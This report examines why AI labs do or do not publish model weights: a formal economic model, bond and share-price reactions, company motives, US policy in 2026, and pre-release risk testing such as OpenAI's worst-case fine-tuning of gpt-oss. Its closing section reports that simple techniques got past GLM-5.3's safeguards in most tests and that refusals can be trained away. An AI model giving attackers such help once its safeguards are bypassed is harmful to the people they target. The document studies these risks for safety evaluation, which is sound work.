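*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar decision as a game between a lab that has trained a general-purpose model and a specialist, such as a medical software firm, that might fine-tune it. They first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The lab then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 1 (all components public, with no restrictions on use). A value just above 0 represents a closed model. Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

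Call the original performance α₀, the improved performance α₁ and the degree of openness ω. Revenue equals α₁. Leaving regulation aside, the lab's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω)

The first term is the lab's income, which is a share δ of the revenue if the model is closed, or an indirect reward ε, representing reputation, if it is open. The second is the cost of preparing an open release, including safety work, and it grows with the model's performance. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, which the lab mostly avoids when customers run it themselves.

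The specialist pays for improvements, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Openness makes the work cheaper but leaves the specialist with more of the running costs. Its best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

With a closed model ω is close to zero, so the specialist improves it hardly at all.

With illustrative values of 0.5 for both δ and ε, and 0.1 for c, a lab with a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) earns 0.04 by keeping it closed. If the lab opens the model fully, the specialist raises performance to 0.55 and the lab earns 0.5 × 0.55 − 0.1, or 0.175. With a strong model (α₀ = 1), the lab earns 0.4 by keeping it closed and loses 0.275 by opening it fully. The lab earns the same either way when α₀ is 0.25, and earns more by staying closed when α₀ is higher.

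Qiu and colleagues reach the same general result when the lab and the specialist bargain over the revenue share without regulation. As a model gets stronger, the lab prefers to close it, because customers will pay for it without a specialist's improvements. A lab with a weak model may prefer partial openness even when the bargain gives it most of the revenue, because the specialist's work increases total revenue. They cite Google's practice of publishing less capable models alongside its closed ones as an example of this behaviour.

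The paper mainly studies regulation such as the EU AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some disclosure duties. In the game, a regulator sets a minimum level of openness and fines labs that fall below it. A lab complies only if the fine exceeds what it would lose by opening up. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can leave both players better off. For strong ones, the rule can at most move money from the lab to the specialist, and if the fine is too small, the lab pays it and stays closed.

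The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the game, the cost of opening a model rises with its performance, while the indirect reward can never exceed the revenue, so strong models are bound to look expensive to open. The game has only one lab, so it can't show what happens when a rival publishes an equivalent model. Qiu and colleagues leave competition between labs for future work. They also don't model the value of waiting, or Google's profits from cloud computing and chips, unless a reader counts those profits as part of ε.

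Qiu and colleagues also compare their results with real releases. Consistent with their theory, they find that more capable models tend to have more closed components, and that the best closed model in each generation beats the best open one. But a lab that withheld its strongest models only because they were the most dangerous would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can't separate Google's commercial motives from the reasons it gives in public.

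### How markets have reacted to releases

Björkegren looks instead at what investors did when labs announced new models. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi had found that interest rates on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren added open models from Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, which gave him 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He measured how rates moved, compared with their usual trend, from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 after. His method accounts for releases whose measurement periods overlapped.

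The rate on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. This difference is unlikely to be chance, although the rise around open releases is less certain and in some of his checks is hard to distinguish from the trend. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. He found no similar split when he divided the models by performance, by distance from the frontier or, among the open ones, by whether a Chinese lab had made them.

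It is unclear why investors would react this way. They may expect open models to lead many more firms to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise interest rates. They may expect faster growth or a greater chance of catastrophe, either of which gives people less reason to save. Labs may also have happened to announce open and closed models when rates were moving for other reasons. Björkegren warns that he has little data and that several explanations fit it.

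Bond rates concern the whole economy, so Google's share price would be more relevant to its decision. In 2023 and 2024, Google's shares did worse around open releases than around closed ones, as did those of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. When Björkegren included later releases, Google's shares did slightly better around open ones. Many of the share-price results are not statistically significant, and he draws no firm conclusion from them.

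Even a clear result would be hard to apply to Gemini. The open releases in Björkegren's sample include both Google's Gemma models and competitors' models. A competitor's free model can take customers from Google, while Gemma may bring it some, so averaging the two doesn't measure the effect of Google's own decision to release a model. The Gemma models were also small, and Google had little revenue to lose by giving them away. Google has never openly released a current Gemini flagship, so there is no investor reaction to measure.

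## Why do other labs publish weights, and will they continue?

Google would lose sales by publishing Gemini's weights. Labs that earn their money from something other than model access have less to lose. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open models.

| Lab | What it mainly sells | Release policy in late 2026 |
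|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Publishes its Nemotron models |
| Amazon | Online retail, cloud computing, its own chips | Publishes Ergo, keeps Nova closed |
| Meta | Advertising | Publishes Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, keeps Muse Wonder closed |
| OpenAI | Model access | Publishes gpt-oss, keeps its flagship GPT models closed |
| Anthropic | Model access | Keeps Claude closed |
| Mistral | Model access and services for companies | Publishes Large 4 |
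| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | Model access | Publish their flagship models |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud computing | Publishes many Qwen models, keeps others closed |

The rule explains why Nvidia publishes weights and, less easily, why Amazon and Meta do. It doesn't explain why Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai give away the weights of models they also sell access to.

### Nvidia and Amazon

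Anyone who downloads a model needs chips to run it, and Nvidia makes most of the graphics cards used for this. In August 2026 Nvidia released a Nemotron model that runs on a single card. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said "Free AI should be great for chips", according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece by the policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee. In March Nvidia had brought eight labs, including Mistral and Perplexity, into a coalition to build open frontier models.

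Nvidia benefits less automatically from open models than Huang's remark implies. OpenAI runs its closed models on Nvidia chips too, so when a customer moves from GPT to an open model, the main change may be who buys the chips. Nvidia gains if free models lead people to use more AI overall, or if they draw work away from Gemini, which Google runs on its own TPUs.

Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive, Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported. Nvidia doesn't seem to have changed course since he left. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, citing CNBC, reported in December that Nvidia planned to expand the Nemotron family.

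Amazon published its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion for each token. Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) quotes Ron Diamant, a vice-president in Amazon's chip division, who saw "a miss in the market" because no American company of Amazon's reputation offered an open-weight model.

A chip executive explained why Amazon released Ergo, and the model is closely tied to Amazon's chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon had optimised Ergo for its own chips, and that it was unclear how easily companies could run it themselves at first. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Ergo produces about 400 tokens a second, and up to 2,200 on a new Amazon chip system. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter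 open AI model* (2026) reports that customers who rent Ergo there also get protection against copyright and similar claims over its output. The weights are free, but developers have several reasons to pay Amazon to run them.

Wei Sun, a Counterpoint analyst cited by UA.News, thinks open models may steer work towards a company's cloud and hardware, but considers it uncertain whether this will bring lasting revenue. Amazon keeps its Nova models closed. At the launch, Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI division, promised more foundation models but did not promise that they would be open.

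### Meta's reversals

Meta earns its money from advertising, $59.36 billion in a single quarter according to PPC Land. It started publishing its Llama models in February 2023. Meta's chief executive argued in a July 2024 essay, excerpted in Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay*, that publishing Llama didn't undercut the company's revenue because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". He also complained that Apple's rules for its phones limited what Meta could build, and Meta didn't want to depend on another company in the same way for AI.

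A year later Zuckerberg was less sure, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, putting it into its own assistant and offering the API only to selected partners. Fortune (2026) judged this even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any developer could buy. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

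Meta resumed publishing weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which argued that the main danger of AI is that a few institutions will control it. The essay promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon". But *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

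Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of those weights on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name. Meta gave the model extra safety training before releasing it. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights need 816 GB, so they would fit in the combined terabyte of memory of two of Apple's largest desktop computers. Meta's claim about American models was about right in October, but Kimi K3 was still ahead on some tasks. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that, in Meta's own tests, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark and K3 scored 85, though Meta's model did better at choosing and using tools.

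By then Meta had a stronger family, Muse Wonder, which it offers only through its API. Zuckerberg's essay may explain the timing. He wrote that labs copy each other's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 at least 66 days after it started selling the model. If Meta does this as a policy, it gives away a model once most of the model's lead is gone. That would be close to what Google does with Gemma, except that Meta's open model is about 26 times larger.

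Meta's business model can't explain its changes of direction, because the company relied on advertising throughout. Advertising revenue makes publishing weights cheap for Meta but gives it no strong reason to do so. Nolan suggests that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a way to stand out and seek political support. That is a plausible explanation for August, but Meta was also behind in April, when it chose to stay closed.

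Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This makes Meta's policy depend a little less on one person's opinion, but it also creates another body that could stop a release.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral

OpenAI sells access to its models and, much like Google, keeps the best ones behind its API. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes. Bhattacharjee attributes the release to alarm at Chinese progress.

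Anthropic hasn't published the weights of any Claude model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. An old, small Claude model would seem to fit that description. Amodei didn't explain why Anthropic hasn't released one, but the commercial and technical reasons that could apply to Google's retired Gemini models could also apply to Claude.

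Mistral competes with both labs and published Large 4 in October 2026. The most likely reason is that it needs to offer companies something OpenAI won't, most obviously a model they can keep on their own premises. This is a guess based on Mistral's position in the market.

### Why Chinese labs publish their largest models

The best evidence about Chinese labs shows how they benefit from publishing weights. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report, finds that Chinese open models are gaining ground with American companies because they are cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and work well enough. Its main example is Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb says that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts, so that its data stays separate. That policy would have ruled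 out buying access from Alibaba's servers in China, so by publishing Qwen's weights, Alibaba reached a customer that it could hardly have reached with a closed model.

But a lab can reach customers through another company's servers without being paid. Qwen's Apache licence lets the American host keep whatever Airbnb pays. Moonshot has dealt with this in Kimi K3's licence, which requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot presumably takes a share of their revenue, so it can earn money from customers who would never send it their data. The licence is fairly direct evidence of a commercial motive, at least for Moonshot.

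A shortage of chips may be another reason. Amodei writes that China can make only limited numbers of them, and the Associated Press describes Chinese companies renting American chips in South-East Asian data centres. A lab that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses little when other companies serve them. The same reasoning applies to Google, which is also short of capacity. This explanation is an inference that fits the labs' circumstances. If it is right, we would expect a lab to close its models once it has enough chips.

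American officials and politicians suspect worse motives. Reuters reports that China hawks fear Beijing is using the models to make American companies dependent on them. Wide adoption could well make companies dependent, but that wouldn't show that anyone planned it. Alibaba's decision to close some of its models would also be hard to reconcile with a central plan.

Several officials also accuse the labs of distillation. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, claimed that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. Shivam reports that in a June letter to the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. That is about 27 exchanges per account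 per day, few enough for each account to pass as an ordinary user. Alibaba denied the allegation. Even if the accusations are true, they explain how a lab could afford to train a strong model but not why it gave the model away, since it could have sold access through an API instead.

Qiu and colleagues offer a less dramatic theory, that by publishing its weights a lab with a weaker model gains more from other people's improvements than it loses in sales. If they are right, Chinese labs are open because they are behind, and each would have less reason to publish as it caught up.

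### Alibaba's closed Qwen models

Alibaba is the clearest case of a Chinese lab that has already held models back. Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it launched in September 2025, was available only through Alibaba's app and API. In April 2026, Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate warned that a lab committed to openness may not stay open forever. He cited Alibaba as an example because its Qwen models are now often proprietary, according to LeMagIT's *IA open weight*.

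Alibaba still publishes open models, including the Qwen3.5 models that competed with Gemma 4 that spring. It seems to have moved from publishing nearly everything to publishing the small and medium models and selling some of the largest, which is also what Google does. Its cloud business lets it profit from open models as Amazon does, but it can also sell a strong closed model to the same customers. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have smaller businesses to protect.

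A lab can also use its licence to limit how others use the weights. K3's licence does this with a revenue threshold. Ergo's restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, according to ABC Money, and Meta published Muse Spark Open under its own licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms". The licences for these three very large models are all more restrictive than Apache 2.0, so developers may have fewer hosts to choose from.

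### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign for open models to K3's debut. The same week Kratsios made his accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. American companies that built on Chinese models, or sold chips to run them, had reason to fear a ban.

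The result was Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Huang posted on 24 July. It argues that open weights could support AI the way open-source software now supports most of the internet. Startups, universities and public bodies could build on advanced models without training their own. They could save expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and run cheaper ones for everything else. Competition would lower prices, and customers would not be locked into one provider.

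On safety, the letter concedes that labs lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that closed models also fail, in ways that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can inspect and adapt. The letter asks the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. It also defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for narrow laws against unlawful copying.

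The 25 original signatories included Nvidia and Dell, which sell hardware, and Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI and Reflection, which build open models. Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also signed. Most of them would gain if models became cheaper. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

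Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two labs as sharing a position against open models. But signing required little of Google or OpenAI, because the letter concerns what the government shouldn't forbid and doesn't oblige anyone to publish a model. Huang himself wrote that the world needs both open and closed frontier models.

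Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic the only frontier lab that declined. Amodei explained why on 27 July, writing that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American companies from using Chinese ones would not address either of his main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be a secret one. The other is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models are potentially riskier here, but the attackers are unlikely to be the law-abiding American businesses that a ban would restrict.

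He supports three measures instead: tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

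Each side's best example supports its own case because the two examples concern different dangers. A company can often repair faulty software within days, so a defender with a good open model has a chance of keeping up with attackers. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is evidence for that. The letter generalises from software to safety as a whole, and that step is weakest for biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population in days.

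Anthropic has a commercial interest in how open models are regulated. The 22 July Axios report notes that closed labs stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. It cites David Sacks, a White House adviser, who has warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules to keep out competitors. Rules against distillation would also protect Claude. But Amodei argued against a ban on Chinese open models, even though it would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

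On the same day, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members share security research, code and models. Shivam lists Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat, Salesforce and SAP among more than 30 companies, and Axios adds Thinking Machines. Hugging Face contributed a safer format for storing models, and Microsoft contributed tools that use several AI agents to find bugs. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The alliance commits companies to more than the letter does, but not to publishing their next flagship models.

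### What Washington decided

The administration's first decision favoured American open models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies how the reviews would work. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing, and only voluntarily, while open models from American companies are exempt (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). The White House has no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026), relaying American reports, adds that the government might still review open models later if their abilities increase sharply.

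The exemption is backwards on safety grounds, because open models are the ones a lab can't withdraw if a test comes too late. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since it spares American open labs a delay that their Chinese competitors don't face. It also gives a lab near the threshold a small incentive to publish its weights.

The US government has been slower to decide about Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight lab on its trade blacklist over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on the practice. Zhou describes limits on government purchasing, support for American open models and technical defences by the labs. Anthropic, for example, no longer lets users edit Claude's side of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

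Three developments in November pointed towards more pressure. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended restricting new uses of Chinese open models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). The administration was considering a rule requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to Reuters, which could not tell whether the plan was gaining support. On 16 November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies have used to train their models.

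By early December, the government had neither banned open models nor punished a Chinese lab for publishing them. Of the November measures, only the chip rule had taken effect. It may matter most to developers in the long run, because a lab that can't train a better model has nothing new to publish. The possibility of restrictions has already changed behaviour. DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's customers wanted an American open model partly because they weren't sure they would keep access to foreign ones.

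### Will the next version be open?

A developer can't count on any particular lab to publish its next flagship. Nvidia is probably the most reliable, because its chip business gains from open models however good they become. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have good records of publishing, but their reasons for doing so could weaken if they caught up with American labs or found enough chips to serve their customers themselves. Meta changed its policy twice in 2026 and now keeps its best models closed. Amazon has published one model. From Meta, Google and OpenAI, a developer can reasonably expect at most an open model somewhat behind the best closed one.

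Betting that at least one lab will publish a strong model is much safer than betting on a particular lab. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four labs each have a 70% chance of opening their next flagship and decide independently. A developer committed to one lab has a 30% chance of being left without an open successor, compared with a 0.8% chance for a developer who could switch to any of the four, because all four would have to stay closed.

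The labs' decisions aren't really independent, though. Three of the most reliable publishers are Chinese, and one American rule on chips or on the use of foreign models could affect all three at once. If there were a 10% chance that an event would put all four labs' models out of reach, the flexible developer's risk would rise from 0.8% to about 11%. Even a somewhat weaker open model from Nvidia, Mistral or Amazon therefore adds more security than another from a Chinese lab.

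## How do labs judge whether a model's weights are safe to release?

A lab with commercial reasons to release a model's weights still has to decide whether other people could use the model to do serious harm. Governments mostly leave that decision to the lab. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds that regulators have so far mainly required labs to disclose how they handle the gravest misuse risks and have seldom required specific safeguards. Nearly all the labs' safety policies cover two of these risks: help with making biological, chemical or similar weapons, and help with cyberattacks.

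### Why an open release needs a stricter test

A lab can sell API access to a model that would be dangerous without safeguards, because it can filter requests and answers, close suspicious accounts and, if all of that fails, withdraw the model. It loses those controls when it publishes the weights. Users can then train away the model's refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them by accident. The lab therefore has to judge an open model by what it could do without safeguards.

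Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that a capability that is tolerable behind an API can be too dangerous to release as open weights. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and Z.ai, the lab that makes the GLM models. They also warn against idealising closed models, since users sometimes bypass an API's safeguards too, though with an API the lab has a chance to notice and respond.

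### From measurement to decision

A lab starts by measuring what the model can do. It can run automated tests, ask experts to try to misuse the model, or compare how well people do a task with and without its help. These tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because a model that fails at a dangerous task might succeed with better tools or instructions. Zhang cites an example from February 2026, when Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still offered the model to the public, but through channels it controlled. A lab with the same doubt about its model would give up that control if it published the weights.

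The lab then tests the model after adapting it as a determined misuser might, so it must first decide who that misuser is. Tse and colleagues describe a range from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with as much money and skill as the lab itself. Testing only what a typical user could achieve alone would understate the danger, because a skilled team can modify a model once and post the result for everyone. Zhang complains that labs often don't state their assumptions about the misuser, and wants them to specify the misuser's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing starts.

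Next, the lab compares the adapted model with what people can already get. A release's marginal risk is the harm it adds beyond existing models and other sources. A model that gives dangerous advice has little marginal risk if people can already download, for free, another model that gives equally useful advice.

Finally, the lab decides whether to release, delay or withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone has modified it for misuse, so the lab can publish the weights. The lab should limit a yellow model to vetted researchers or an API while it considers a wider release. A red model crosses a line, such as giving meaningful help with a biological attack, and the lab should suspend its release.

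Google's phased rollout of Argon is an example of a delay for a closed model, whose safeguards the lab can keep adjusting after release. A delay before an open release is useful only for measures that will last once the weights are out. For example, defenders can use the time to repair software, but extra refusal training may not last long.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI followed most of these steps before it published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed a misuser with specialist skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't train one like it from scratch. Using OpenAI's best methods, they made one version for biology and another for hacking.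 They also confirmed that further training could reduce refusals to almost nothing without making the model less capable. OpenAI did not release the adapted versions.

To judge whether gpt-oss was too dangerous to release, OpenAI used the "High" capability level from its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that its closed model o3 fell below this level, so if the adapted version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would probably fall below it too.

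For biology, the researchers estimated what a clever misuser might extract from a closed model by testing a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They also tested three strong open models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Adapted gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
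| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to separate |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not tested |
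| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not tested |

Training on 264 practice challenges barely improved the model's hacking results. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

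"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model's weights.

The comparison may overstate the marginal risk, because the researchers adapted gpt-oss for misuse but did not adapt its open rivals. On most of the biology tests, at least one open rival performed at or near the level of unadapted gpt-oss without web browsing. But OpenAI used limited training data and simple tools, so someone misusing the model might get more out of it than OpenAI did. Most of the tests also used harmless substitutes for the real tasks. OpenAI was judging its own product, though SecureBio's results support the same conclusion.

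The method also relied on a stronger closed model that was still below the danger level. By the time gpt-oss came out, OpenAI was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so a lab that wanted to release the weights of a model that capable would need a different argument for its safety.

### How far marginal risk can justify a release

The basic argument from marginal risk is sound. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives honest users of something useful. A lab that ignored the available alternatives might withhold models that would add almost no risk.

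A lab's estimate of how much risk a release adds depends on which alternatives it counts. A closed model is a fair comparison only if people who want to misuse it can get dangerous help from it, and its provider may later improve the safeguards or withdraw it. Two models with equal test scores can also differ in how easy they are to run or modify. A small model that matches a huge one could add considerable risk because it can run on ordinary computers.

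The argument is weakest when labs apply it repeatedly. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some measure of dangerous capability, and everyone agrees that 60 is too dangerous to publish. If each lab may publish a model that scores up to two points more than the last one, ten permitted releases could raise the score from 40 to 60. This could happen without any lab acting in bad faith, because each can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than one already available.

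Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise labs to consider absolute risk as well. In the example, that would mean refusing to publish anything that scores 60, however close the existing open models are. This ceiling works well while every capable lab respects it. Once one lab has published a model above it, the others prevent much less harm by withholding theirs, and the argument from marginal risk becomes strong again. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable guide for one lab's decision, but a poor rule for all labs to follow unless they combine it with a fixed limit.

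### What Google's published policies settle

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google commits to testing its frontier models for signs that they are approaching a level, and to reviewing its safeguards before releasing a model that has reached one.

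The framework is mainly concerned with protecting weights from theft. Google reasons that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous capability. It therefore recommends a degree of security for each level, with the strictest for models that could automate AI research. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of such a model, since anyone could then obtain them.

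The model card for Google's open-weights model Gemma 3 covers child safety, other harmful content and unfair portrayals of social groups. Google tested the model without external filters and found few violations of its policies, though it used only English prompts. At launch, Google also said it had tested whether Gemma 3 could help people make harmful substances, because the model's scientific skills had improved, and that the results indicated a low risk.

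The card gives no results for a version adapted for misuse. Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma report, along with Meta's for Llama 3, as examples of labs estimating harm from how often the released model refuses requests. They consider this a serious flaw, because a determined attacker will modify the model. The flaw mattered less for early Gemma models, which were too weak to be very dangerous whoever used them, but it matters more as small models improve.

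Google doesn't appear to have published a rule for choosing between open and closed release. In its 2024 submission to the US government, it asked for a very high safety threshold for frontier weights, but gave no score or test for showing that a model meets it. The capability levels imply an upper limit on what Google could responsibly publish. Below that limit, they don't explain why Google publishes a 31-billion-parameter Gemma but keeps a small, cheap Gemini closed, so an outsider can't tell from its policies whether it made a particular decision for safety or for money.

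### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a much more capable model, tested the marginal-risk argument. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had trained it to find software vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model became better at exploiting flaws than Z.ai had intended. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks.

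Z.ai gave selected security partners early access and held the weights back for about two weeks to finish its safety checks. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Z.ai also said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. It could enforce that restriction on its own servers, but not on a downloaded copy that still had those hacking abilities.

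A month after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic published its own tests comparing the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

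The researchers also had people work with the model. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack over a day, with less than an hour of supervision from a researcher. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Anthropic ran the tests in isolated environments and reported the browser flaws to the software's maintainer.

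GLM-5.3 refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude. Part of that difference comes from openness, since outsiders can't alter Claude's weights. But the technique with the 64% success rate needed no access to the weights, so GLM-5.3 would have had that weakness even as a closed model. Outside developers posted altered versions within days of the release, which suggests the two-week delay had not produced durable safeguards.

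Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* was sceptical. It pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and was considering a stock-market listing, that altered versions of open models were not new, and that running this one would take enormous computing power.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, and some exists. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and Anthropic said its own findings on capability broadly matched. CAISI had also found in July that the safeguards on the previous model, GLM-5.2, did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. The need for computing power would exclude many casual attackers, but not a well-funded criminal group. Even renting the 32-card cluster that Hyperstack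 used for Kimi K3 would cost only about $512 for eight hours.

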